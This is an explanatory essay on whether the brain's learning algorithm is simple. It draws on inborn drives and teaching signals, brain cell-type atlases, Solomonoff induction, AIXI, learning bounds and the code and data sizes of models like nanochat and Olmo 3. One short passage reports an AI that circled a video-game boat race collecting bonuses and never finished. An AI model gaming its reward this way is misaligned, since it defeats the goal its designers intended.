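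Other studies suggest that the match with higher areas depends more on training. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found that small networks trained on few examples match the higher visual areas poorly, and that larger networks and more data improve the match most in those areas. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied network size, amount of training and type of picture, and found that all three affected how closely a network resembled the human brain. The networks came to resemble early visual areas first and needed much more training to resemble the prefrontal cortex.

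Evolution may still achieve a lot through architecture alone. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used simulated evolution to select convolutional architectures for their similarity to the brain. The selected networks matched brain recordings better than networks trained to classify pictures, even though their connection strengths were random. The match is less surprising because the search used brain data, but the search could choose only the wiring plan, which a genome could pass on in relatively few bits.

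Fruit flies seem to inherit a finished visual system. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes the fly's visual centre as close to a literal convolutional network, with the same pattern of connections repeated across a hexagonal grid. Flies raised in darkness develop almost the same circuits and behaviour as other flies, so visual experience seems to contribute little. Short rules can therefore build working vision in an insect. The human visual cortex probably depends more on experience, since people see badly if doctors remove their dense cataracts only late in childhood.

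### A head start from evolution

Some researchers who think evolution gives the cortex a useful starting state call this "evolutionary pretraining". They compare the cortex to a neural network that has trained on one set of tasks and can quickly learn another. Byrnes rejects the comparison because a pretrained network produces useful output from the start, and he thinks the cortex does not.

A starting state can also help without doing anything useful at first. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, simulated evolution on a small network that had to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. Their method works like this:

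1. A program creates 100 networks with random connections.
2. Each network trains on the facts for 100 rounds.
3. The program measures how well each network does after training and chooses parents from the best three.
4. Each child inherits a parent's connections as they were before training, with small random changes.
5. The cycle repeats for 4,000 generations.

Because children never inherit what their parents learned, selection can favour only starting states that lead to good performance after training. A network with random connections needed 1,597 rounds of training on average to exceed 99% accuracy, while one that started with the evolved connections needed 148. Before training, however, the evolved networks were no better at the task than those at the start of the simulation. In a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the evolved network kept the pole up for about five steps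 out of a possible 1,000, no better than an untrained one.

Evolving this speed took a lot of training. If every generation had 100 networks, evolution used about 40 million rounds of training to save each later learner about 1,450. The savings exceed the training used only after nearly 28,000 learners have benefited. That would be inefficient for a single project, but in a species all later descendants can benefit.

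The result has serious limitations. The editors of *eLife*, which published the study with its reviews, called the evidence incomplete. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that train briefly, pick up random noise and train again without selection, to see how much selection contributes. That reviewer also noted that every generation faced the same task, whereas evolution has to prepare an animal for many. Another reviewer considered the method a rediscovery. In 2017, Chelsea Finn and colleagues had published a procedure that finds starting connections from which a network can learn new tasks in a few steps, and others later replaced part of it with simulated evolution. The networks in the study also inherit every connection strength exactly, which no large brain could do. Midler and Vazquez partly acknowledge this, and suggest reading each connection as a coarse link between brain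 regions rather than as a synapse.

How much a useful starting state would weaken claim (c) depends on what it does at birth. If it produces useful behaviour, as the chicks' seems to, the animal doesn't learn that behaviour from its surroundings. A few such inborn abilities would hardly affect (c) as a claim about adults, who also learn to read, cook and do arithmetic. They would matter more if much of later learning depends on them, as Spelke thinks, because a learner without them might never acquire the rest.

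If the starting state only makes learning faster, (c) still holds in full. The evolved networks fit Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch because their output was useless until they trained, even though their connections were far from random. But a child's speed of learning would then be a poor guide to how good the brain's learning algorithm is. Midler and Vazquez used the same learning rule for the network that needed 1,597 rounds and the one that needed 148. An engineer who copied that rule but started from random connections would get the slower learner.

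The genome can't list the brain's connections one by one. Any detailed wiring present at birth would have to come from rules that set many connections at once, as in the g-net experiments, or from activity that trains the brain before birth, such as retinal waves.

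## Inborn rewards and other teaching signals

Genes can also influence what an animal learns by specifying the signals that train it, without setting any of its connections. The brain's learning algorithm could then be simple even if the circuits that produce these teaching signals were complex. The animal would still learn its abilities within its lifetime, as claim (c) requires, but its inherited design would be longer than the learning algorithm alone.

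Most teaching signals in machine learning come from a loss function or a reward. A loss function, also called a cost function, is a formula for how badly a learner is doing, and training adjusts the learner to make the result smaller. For each word of its training text, a language model's loss is

*L* = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives about 10 bits.

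A reward is a score for the results of an action. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and received +1 for winning and −1 for losing. This score gives a learner less information than a language model's training loss does, because a −1 at the end of a game doesn't show which move was the mistake. But the rule that scores a finished game takes only a few lines of code, and all of AlphaZero's strategy came from learning to win.

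### Different cost functions for different areas

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, proposed that evolution has given the brain many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as an animal grows up. They saw no reason to expect a general-purpose learner, however powerful, to learn exactly what a person needs to know in the order the person needs it. They also suggested that specifying a cost function in the genes may take much less information than specifying the solution an animal learns from it.

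Their main example is how an infant could learn to recognise hands. Hands show an infant what people do, but they take up little of what it sees, and a network that only looks for common patterns might miss them. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published a computer model that gets around this problem:

1. An inborn detector looks for places where one moving thing sets another in motion.
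2. It marks whatever caused the motion as a probable hand.
3. A learner uses the marked images as examples of what hands look like, and can then recognise a hand at rest.
4. Another learner uses the same examples to find hands from their position on the body.
5. Each learner's results provide further examples for the other.

The model can then learn where people are looking, on the assumption that faces tend to point towards hands. The learners can do better than the crude detector that trains them. They use shape and position, so together they can find hands that the detector misses because it relies only on motion.

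Marblestone and colleagues suggest that infants learn about faces in a similar way. An infant could start with a simple rule that looks for two dark dots above a line, and signals from areas that process social rewards could later train the same part of the brain to tell expressions apart. Indigo buntings also learn in stages. They memorise the constellations while still in the nest, long before they use them to migrate.

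A cost function is useful only if the brain can find changes that reduce it. If the brain adjusted one synapse at a time and checked the result, trying each of its hundred trillion synapses once would take about 3,000 years, even at a thousand tests a second. Artificial networks use backpropagation, which uses a single error to calculate how every parameter should change. Marblestone and colleagues describe several ways that neurons might do something similar, but they call these theories preliminary.

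Their proposal is compatible with cortical uniformity, which allows areas to have different teaching signals. Sharing one method of minimising cost functions would also help evolution, because improving that method would benefit every area, and changing one area's cost function wouldn't affect the others. But they don't commit to a single method, and they also expect the brain to need specialised structures for memory, attention and planning. They compare the result to Minsky's society of mind, with cost functions and trainable networks in place of his agents.

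### How an inborn drive could attach to a learned idea

In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes works out in more detail where the teaching signals might come from. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, the parts that learn from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem, which is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He compares the steering circuits to what programmers call business logic, code that meets specific practical requirements one by one. Tax software, for example, might have a line that attaches a certain form if a company is in California. A similar inborn rule might be that an animal short of food should feel hungry, get a reward for finding food, and become less fertile and less sensitive to pain.

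These circuits need their own sensory processing. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genes can't specify which of its neurons will come to respond to snakes, so they can't connect those neurons to a fear response. The superior colliculus can trigger the response instead, because it has inborn detectors for a few important sights. Byrnes therefore doesn't think it's wasteful for the brain to process vision in both places.

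But people also have strong feelings about things that no inborn detector could recognise. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone gives the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel ashamed, yet no fixed circuit in the brainstem could have a concept of a scientist. Byrnes's answer is that the brain learns to predict its own inborn reactions. Marblestone explains how this might work for laughter:

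1. A fixed circuit sets off laughter when an animal detects mild danger, such as a tickle, and has no other sign of serious trouble.
2. A learned predictor, which Byrnes calls a Thought Assessor, receives signals from many neurons in the learning regions and predicts when the animal is about to laugh.
3. The predictor strengthens its connections from neurons that help it predict correctly and weakens the others.
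4. As the child learns more abstract concepts, the predictor learns which of them go with laughter. It might respond to peekaboo at first and to an awkward remark years later.
5. The predictor's output goes back to the steering circuits, which can then produce laughter or a reward when nobody has touched the child. The reward in turn affects what the child learns next.

The genes would have to specify the laughter circuit and the predictor's learning rule, but nothing about jokes.

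Some of this has experimental support. In 2023 Natalie Gloveli, Michael Brecht and colleagues reported that rats played less and responded less to tickling when the researchers blocked activity in part of the midbrain, the top section of the brainstem. Byrnes places the laughter circuit in the hypothalamus, but both regions belong to his Steering Subsystem. The researchers didn't look for a predictor.

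### Teaching signals in birds, flies and mice

Songbirds are better evidence that a brain can generate its own teaching signals. A young bird memorises an adult's song, then practises it thousands of times, and its brain compares each attempt with the memory. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, respond to how well a note came out. Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues showed this in zebra finches in 2016 by playing sounds that distorted one syllable some of the times the birds sang it. Dopamine activity fell after a distorted syllable and rose when the birds heard the same syllable undistorted. The birds got no food or other prize for a good note, so the reward came from their own judgement of their singing. According to Asterisk, the error signals fade when a bird sings to a mate, which keeps it from changing its song during courtship.

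Byrnes's imagined bird inherits a standard for good song, so its genes would have to describe the song in some way. Real songbirds that copy a tutor need to inherit only a tendency to memorise what adults sing and a way to compare their own attempts with it. Marblestone thinks the comparison may depend on something like a Thought Assessor, but Gadagkar's experiment doesn't test this, because it would have come out the same way if the comparing circuit were inborn.

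The fruit fly brain has several teaching signals. It contains about 140,000 neurons, including about 20 types of dopamine neuron. Marblestone and colleagues describe how these types connect to separate compartments of the mushroom body, a structure involved in smell. In each compartment, the dopamine signal trains a different response to odours. The mushroom body's input wiring differs between genetically identical flies, so the fly combines partly random wiring and learned connections with a fixed set of teaching signals. Some of these signals could overlap, so there may be fewer than 20 distinct ones.

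Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard found a steering circuit for a social need in mice. One set of neurons in the hypothalamus is active while a mouse is alone and drives it to seek company. Another set is active when the mouse meets other mice again and produces something like satiety. The Transmitter compares the pair to a thermostat. Dulac's group also found that mice need touch to satisfy this drive. That fits Byrnes's model well, because an inborn circuit can detect touch without any concept of another mouse.

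None of these studies found the kind of predictor Byrnes describes. The best evidence for one comes from older work on dopamine, which showed that some neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Calculating this difference requires a prediction of reward. Byrnes proposes perhaps hundreds or thousands of other predictors, for reactions such as crying, goosebumps or running away. Marblestone, who finds the theory promising, says it is "far from validated in its details" and that testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects.

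### What the number of cell types shows

Complicated inborn circuits should leave traces in the brain's cells. In 2023 several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain that sorted cells into types by which genes were active. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) lists 5,205 clusters of neurons. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) divides the brain into 12 main regions and counts how many types make up 95% of the cells mapped in each. The midbrain had the most types, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the lower parts of the brainstem. The cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons but fewer types. The human hypothalamus is also varied, with more than 450 types of cell in an atlas called HYPOMAP, according to the University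 of Cambridge.

Chen and Macosko, whose laboratories produced one of the mouse atlases, describe the pattern with a power law:

*T* = *cN*<sup>*k*</sup>

Here *T* is the number of cell types in a region, *N* is the number of neurons, and *c* and *k* are constants. If *k* is 1, a region with twice as many neurons has twice as many types. They find that *k* is below 1 across the learning regions, so larger regions mostly repeat the same types. It is above 1 across the steering regions, so the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons. They conclude that evolution expands the learning regions by copying modules and the steering regions by adding new circuits.

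Their review has not been peer-reviewed. They thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems and for help with the writing, so their interpretation is not independent support for his theory, although the cell counts don't depend on it.

A count of cell types is only a rough guide to how complicated an algorithm is. The number depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. The atlas with 5,205 clusters of neurons also groups the same neurons into 29 broad classes. Two neurons of different types may also compute much the same thing. A small number of types doesn't prove that the cortex's algorithm is simple either. A computer chip with only a few types of transistor can run any program, and a complicated learning rule could operate inside every cell of a single type.

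A better reason to expect the number of cell types to rise with the amount of inborn wiring is that growing neurons use molecules to find their targets, so genes can give a separate wiring rule to a group of cells that differs chemically from its neighbours. The number of types limits how many groups the genes can wire separately in this way. If a genome had to store one byte for the strength of the connection from each of the 5,205 clusters to every other, the table would take about 27 megabytes, less than half of the 64 megabytes in the estimate of functional DNA. For 450 types, it would take about 200 kilobytes, roughly eight times the length of nanoGPT's two files. These are only illustrations, since most types never connect to most others, but they show that inborn circuits could easily take up more of the design than the learning algorithm and still fit in the genome.

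The cortex has also gained some new types of neuron. *Human neocortical expansion involves glutamatergic neuron diversification* compared an area of the human temporal lobe with two areas of the mouse cortex and found more varied neurons in the human upper layers. Average cell body size doubled from the top of these layers to the bottom in people but stayed the same in mice. So the human cortex didn't grow purely by copying, although a few extra types are a small change compared with the variety in the brainstem.

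Even if the brainstem's variety reflects complicated algorithms, many of them don't produce teaching signals for the cortex. Chen and Macosko use swallowing as an example of steering circuitry. Dozens of muscles must contract in the right order, and the circuit has to coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the lungs. An AI that doesn't swallow wouldn't need this circuit. The atlases are good evidence that the brain inherits many specialised circuits, but they can't show how many of those circuits produce teaching signals.

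### Whether a capable learner needs a complicated teacher

Recent AI is the main reason to doubt that a capable learning system needs many different teaching signals. In 2016, Marblestone and colleagues expected machine learning to make increasing use of several cost functions that train different parts of a network. But language models learn most of what they know by predicting the next word, without separate cost functions for grammar, geography and arithmetic. Developers then train them further with a few other signals, such as people's ratings of their answers.

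Language models show that a learner can become very capable without hundreds of specialised teaching signals, but they had help that an animal doesn't get. People wrote the training text about what interested them, so human drives had already filtered the data, whereas an infant has to pick out speech and faces from everything else it sees and hears. Language models also need far more text than a child does, perhaps partly because the child has better teaching signals.

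AlphaZero could lose millions of games and start again, but an animal that fails once to avoid a predator may die. A reward only for surviving or having offspring would also come too late to teach a young animal much. Natural selection would therefore have favored rewards for intermediate steps, such as eating, exploring and playing. Much of the complexity of these inborn rewards may be a response to the dangers of an animal's life rather than something that intelligence requires.

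### Drives for competence and drives for human goals

Byrnes makes a related distinction in *Two subsystems* between inborn drives that a mind may need to become intelligent and drives that only determine what it wants. The size of the human steering system matters to an AI developer mainly if intelligence requires the drives in that system.

Byrnes's best candidate for a necessary drive is curiosity. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from points has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers made progress by also rewarding programs for reaching unfamiliar situations. Byrnes thinks a human-like AI would need a similar reward early on, but could later do without it because it would have learned that information is useful. Curiosity might not be enough, since a curious machine could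 spend its time studying the shapes of clouds, so he suggests adding a drive to pay attention to people and language. This could be simple to build, since software can already tell speech from other sounds. He says he doesn't know what other drives it would need.

Byrnes puts hunger, fear of spiders, sympathy, guilt and the desire for status among the drives that intelligence doesn't need. For the social drives, his evidence is that people differ greatly in them without losing general intelligence. He describes "high-functioning sociopaths" he has known, who could reason, plan and understand ethics perfectly well but didn't care about being ethical. This is a reasonable argument about sympathy and guilt, but it is less convincing for social drives as a whole because, as he acknowledges, these people still seem to have some, such as a preference for manipulating people rather than objects.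 Without any interest in other people, a child might never learn to talk.

Byrnes also points to the relative size of the learning regions. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 51% of a chicken's and 22% of a frog's. This suggests that cleverer animals owe their intelligence more to larger learning regions than to more elaborate drives. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because human brains are also about three times the size of chimpanzee brains.

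If he is right, an engineer could leave out most human drives and still build a capable system. But the engineer would have to supply some other reward, and a simple reward can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Chen and Macosko recall an AI that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game but never finished, because it scored more by going round in circles and collecting bonuses. Copying the drives behind human kindness might help avoid such results in more powerful systems, but nobody yet knows how the brain produces those drives. Byrnes expects developers to leave them out at first, because a system can become capable without them.

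## What a short learning program can do in theory and in machines

An AI without hunger, guilt or the desire for status would still need a learning algorithm. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described one that can learn any pattern a computer could generate. Its definition takes only a few lines, but no computer can run it.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method predicts how a sequence will continue, for example a string of ones and zeros. It treats every possible program as a guess about what is producing the sequence, and gives more weight to short programs:

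1. Choose a machine and consider every program that could run on it.
2. Give a program of *L* bits a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the digits so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, do the same for those that print a 0, and predict the digit with the larger total.
5. When the next digit arrives, go back to step 3.

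The total weight behind a sequence *x* is

*M*(*x*) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. The probability that a 1 comes next is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*), where *x*1 is the sequence followed by a 1.

Suppose the first million digits alternate between 0 and 1. The programs "alternate forever" and "alternate a million times, then print only ones" both fit them. The second program is longer because it has to contain the number and the new rule. If that takes 40 extra bits, it has about a trillionth of the first program's weight.

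If a program of *L* bits produces the sequence, the method makes at most *L* mistakes, however long the sequence is. A pattern with a 1,000-bit program, for example, causes at most 1,000 mistakes. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, provided that no program is the beginning of another. Whenever the method predicts the wrong digit, the programs that predicted that digit have at least half of the remaining weight, and step 3 discards them. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total. The total cannot fall below 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, because the program that produces the sequence has that weight and is never discarded.

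Many real sequences are partly random, so even someone who knew the exact probabilities would make some errors. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), if that person would make *E* errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most *E* plus a multiple of the square root of *E*, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities.

Step 3 makes the method impossible to run. Some programs go on forever without printing another digit, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, and its answer would approach the right one, but it could never calculate how close it was.

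The choice of machine in step 1 also matters. Someone could design a machine with a one-bit instruction for any pattern they chose, and the method would then give that pattern a high probability from the start. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) lists the formal definition of a "natural" machine among the field's open problems. With unlimited data the choice hardly matters, because one machine can imitate another using a fixed number of extra bits. An animal has only one lifetime of data, so the choice could matter a great deal there.

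### AIXI

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended the idea from prediction to action. His agent, AIXI, takes an action in each cycle and gets back an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could be its environment, weights them by length as Solomonoff did, and picks the action that leads to the most reward on average. With *a* for actions, *x* for what comes back and *r* for the reward it contains, the whole agent fits on one line:

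*a*<sub>*k*</sub> = arg max<sub>*a*<sub>*k*</sub></sub> Σ<sub>*x*<sub>*k*</sub></sub> … max<sub>*a*<sub>*m*</sub></sub> Σ<sub>*x*<sub>*m*</sub></sub> (*r*<sub>*k*</sub> + … + *r*<sub>*m*</sub>) Σ<sub>*q*</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>

Here *k* is the current cycle and *m* the last one. The final sum covers every program *q* that would return exactly *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*m*</sub> in response to the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>*m*</sub>. The alternating "max" and Σ signs mean that AIXI plans ahead by choosing the best action at each of its own turns and averaging over what the environment might do in between.

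Hutter offers AIXI partly as a definition of the problem that AI researchers are trying to solve. He points out that with unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial but driving a car would not, because nobody has stated exactly what driving well involves. AIXI would need only a reward to define the task.

AIXI can't run on any computer either, so Hutter designed a version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and gives each one at most *t* steps. Its computing time grows in proportion to *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. A computable method can still be far too slow to use. For programs of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, a machine performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about 40,000 years for a single decision, even if every program finished in one step. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* mentions another way to make the scheme computable,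 Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

The theory has gaps even with unlimited computing power. Hutter's results on AIXI are weaker than the results on prediction, and *Algorithmic Randomness* says they don't yet "allay all doubts". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI's usual assumptions fail in a world that contains other AIXI agents, because AIXI doesn't consider such worlds. This is a serious omission in a theory of general intelligence, since people spend much of their lives predicting other people who are predicting them.

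AIXI is still good evidence that a general learner doesn't need a long description when computing power is unlimited. A practical learner might need a longer one to save time or data. Animals have always had limited computing power, so AIXI gives little reason to think the brain's design must be short.

### No free lunch, and why learning works anyway

Some computer scientists have argued that a single learner can't be good at everything. In 1996 David Wolpert proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learners that see some examples with yes-or-no labels and have to guess the labels of others. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling the examples, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen labels right.

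For example, three binary digits can make eight inputs. Suppose each input is labelled yes or no, and a learner has seen seven of the labels and must guess the eighth. Those seven labels fit two complete labellings, one where the eighth is yes and one where it is no. If both are equally likely, no method of guessing can do better than a coin toss.

The theorem assumes that all labellings are equally likely, and nearly all of them have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are very different. Fewer than about one in a million random strings can be shortened by 21 bits or more, whereas real data can often be shortened a great deal. To show this, they trained networks to predict the labels in several datasets, then used the networks to compress those labels. A plain list of labels for photographs in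 ten categories takes about 3.3 bits per photograph. A compressed network, its code and a record of its mistakes are together enough to recover the list, and they took far less space.

They also tested whether a network designed for one kind of data has a useful bias for other kinds. They took tables on topics such as advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged each row as a small image, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Neighbouring cells in these images have no particular relation to each other, so filters designed for photographs shouldn't have much of an advantage. Even so, the networks compressed the correct labels well enough for the researchers to prove that the networks would do better than chance on new rows.

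In another experiment, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, gave much higher probability to number sequences that come from short formulas than to those that need long ones. Language models with random, untrained parameters had a similar bias, so some of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simple answers can do well in many fields. This is a convincing reply to the claim that the no free lunch theorems prove every task needs its own algorithm, though it doesn't show that one learner is best at every task.

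A simple pattern can also be impossible to learn in practice. A modern cipher can produce a stream of digits from a 256-bit secret key and a program of a few thousand bits. Solomonoff's method would predict the stream almost perfectly after a few thousand mistakes at most, but as far as anyone knows, no learner that could run on a real computer would do better than chance.

### How much data a hypothesis needs

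A preference for short hypotheses also helps a learner avoid being fooled by coincidences. Suppose a learner finds a hypothesis that correctly labels all of its *m* training examples, and that someone could write this hypothesis in *L* bits. With probability at least 1 − *d*, its error rate on new examples is at most

(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / *m*

This is one form of the Occam bound, named after the medieval philosopher associated with the advice to prefer simple explanations. It follows from a short calculation:

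1. A hypothesis with an error rate above *e* has a chance of at most (1 − *e*)<sup>*m*</sup> of labelling *m* random examples correctly, which is less than e<sup>−*em*</sup>, where the upright e is the constant 2.718….
2. There are 2<sup>*L*</sup> strings of *L* bits, so the chance that any bad hypothesis of that length survives is at most 2<sup>*L*</sup>e<sup>−*em*</sup>.
3. Setting this chance equal to *d* and solving for *e* gives the bound.

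For an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, a 100-bit hypothesis needs about 7,200 examples, and a one-megabyte hypothesis about 550 million. Each additional bit adds about 69 examples.

Under the bound, choosing between learners also takes few extra examples. A program can contain 1,000 learning algorithms, try them all and keep the one that works best. Recording the choice takes 10 bits, which adds about 690 to the number of examples the bound requires. Goldblum and colleagues make a similar argument and found in experiments that choosing among many models caused little harm. So even if different tasks need different learners, one program could include them all, though it would be longer than a program with a single learner.

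Few real learners label every training example correctly. For the others, Goldblum and colleagues use a weaker bound, in which the error rate on new examples exceeds the rate on old ones by at most

√((*L* ln 2 + ln(1/*d*)) / 2*m*)

Keeping the difference below 1% with a 100-bit hypothesis then takes about 360,000 examples, fifty times as many.

These numbers are guarantees, and a learner may need far fewer examples. A trained network often has more parameters than examples, so the bound would be useless if *L* counted every parameter in full. But many trained networks can be described much more briefly, and the shorter length gives a useful bound. Both bounds also assume that the examples are independent and come from the same source as the later tests, whereas each moment of a child's life depends heavily on the one before. They also leave out the computation needed to find a hypothesis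 that fits the examples, and finding one may be impossible in practice.

*L* also depends on the description language, which is a prior because someone has to choose it before seeing any data. Suppose a hypothesis takes one megabyte to write from scratch, but 900 kilobytes of it are already in the learner's built-in library. Then only 100 kilobytes remain to be specified, and the guarantee requires about 55 million examples instead of 550 million.

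Any information missing from a learner's prior has to come from the data. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so identifying one arbitrary hypothesis among all those that fit in a megabyte takes at least eight million labels. Turing made the same kind of argument about the difficulty of teaching a child machine a poem by punishment alone. Pictures and sentences carry much more than one bit each.

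Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much a short program's success depends on the model it is given. They looked for short programs that could make a language model solve school maths problems. A program could contain a compressed prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the model's parameters. A 545-byte program got 72% of the problems right when given the trained 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. No program they tried got more than 1.1% right when given a smaller Olmo 3 with random parameters. After the smaller model had learned to predict ordinary text, the best result was 67.6%.

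Those 545 bytes are a short description only on a machine that already holds the model's parameters. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also do not count the code of software libraries.

### The size of a program, its weights and its data

Karpathy's nanochat is a whole training program that is much smaller than the model it produces. According to its README, the code is 333,989 characters in 44 files, or about 334 kilobytes. The standard model has 561 million parameters, which take up 2.2 gigabytes at four bytes each, nearly 7,000 times as much as the code.

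The training text is larger still. The README's rule of thumb is 20 tokens for every parameter and 4.8 characters for every token, where a token is a word or part of a word. That makes about 54 billion characters. (The 24 gigabytes that Willison gives for the same text is probably its compressed size.)

Karpathy compares talking to the $100 model with talking to a kindergartener. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, it gets about 31%. A longer-trained version of Olmo 3 gets 86%, though the two projects may not test in exactly the same way. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the models together with their data, code and costs, so the two projects can be set side by side:

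| | nanochat | Olmo 3, 32B version |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 334 KB | several separate repositories |
| Weights, at four bytes a parameter | 2.2 GB | 128 GB |
| Main training text, at 4.8 characters a token | 54 GB | 26 TB |
| Training time | 4 hours on 8 processors | about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 |
| Approximate cost | $100 | $2.75 million |

Code length is a poor guide to what a system can do, because a larger network doesn't necessarily need a longer program. To train a nanochat that slightly outperforms GPT-2, a user makes three small changes to one script to download more text, add layers and keep the processors from running out of memory. Training then takes about 12 hours instead of four. The 1.9-billion-parameter version costs about $800 and, according to Karpathy, still falls far short of models like GPT-5.

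This makes it harder to judge Nielsen's doubt in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?* that anyone will ever write human-level intelligence in a thousand lines. He doesn't say whether the training data would count towards the total. If Karpathy is right that everything beyond microgpt's 200 lines only adds efficiency, a thousand lines might be enough for the algorithm of a very capable system, though not for everything the system learned.

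### Software, data preparation and human examples

nanochat's 334 kilobytes don't include PyTorch. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* counts 920,576 lines in PyTorch's underlying code, including the parts for graphics processors. OpenNN is a competing library that advertises its own small size, so it has a reason to emphasise the number, but it used a standard counting tool. At forty characters a line, PyTorch would take up about 37 megabytes, 110 times as much as nanochat.

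Most of that code exists for speed or for features that nanochat never uses. The algorithm itself needs very little of it. In Karpathy's microgpt, one short Python class does the calculus. It handles addition, multiplication, powers, logarithms, exponentials and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each operation stores how much its result would change if one of its inputs changed slightly. The program then works backwards from the final error, multiplying these numbers together to find how each parameter contributed. PyTorch does the same calculation much faster by working on large blocks of numbers at once.

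People also put a lot of work into the training text. For Olmo 3, researchers cleaned a collection of 9 trillion tokens, removed duplicates, converted academic PDFs to plain text and repeated the documents they rated higher in quality. They tested different mixtures on small models before choosing one for the large models. Many of these decisions take few bits to record, but they determine what the network learns.

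Models also train on examples that teach them how to answer. Willison lists 568,000 of them for nanochat's middle stage of training, including 8,000 school maths problems, and another 21,400 for the last stage. Olmo 3's developers also used synthetic examples with long written-out reasoning. When other language models write such examples, the new model learns partly from networks whose own training text isn't included in the count.

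A few hundred kilobytes of code, running on tens of megabytes of supporting software, can therefore turn terabytes of carefully selected human writing into a capable system, with the learning algorithm making up a tiny part of that total.

### One architecture for text, pictures, sound and robots

The same short program can learn from very different kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers in language, vision and speech once used separate hand-designed methods, then moved to a few kinds of neural network, and have increasingly settled on transformers. A transformer takes a list of tokens, each represented by a row of numbers, and repeatedly updates each row using information from the others. To use it on a new kind of data, a programmer mainly has to turn the data into such a list.

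For text, the tokens are words or parts of words. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treated each square as a token. For sound, a program charts how loud each pitch is over time, then splits the chart into short slices. OpenAI's Whisper (2022), which handles sound in roughly this way, learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of recordings.

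A program that predicts the next token can also control a robot. In 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind introduced Gato, a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters that could chat, describe pictures, play video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They converted each joint reading and movement command into one of 1,024 possible tokens, so Gato could move the arm by predicting the next tokens. It used the same trained parameters for all 604 of its tasks. However, Gato learned most of its control skills by imitating recordings of expert performance, and many of those recordings came from programs that had each been trained on one task.

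These systems are the closest machines come to cortical uniformity. They show that one learning rule and one wiring plan can serve seeing, hearing, language and movement, as would be true of the brain under claim (b). Programmers still divide up the data differently for some tasks, much as the ear and the eye deliver signals in different forms.

A more general architecture may need more data, as expected from the Occam bound. The transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on labelled photographs had to learn from them most of what a convolutional network assumes from the start. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million photographs, but better when trained on about 300 million.

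### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the history of AI shows that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He explains that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but a few years later someone with a faster machine and a more general method overtakes them.

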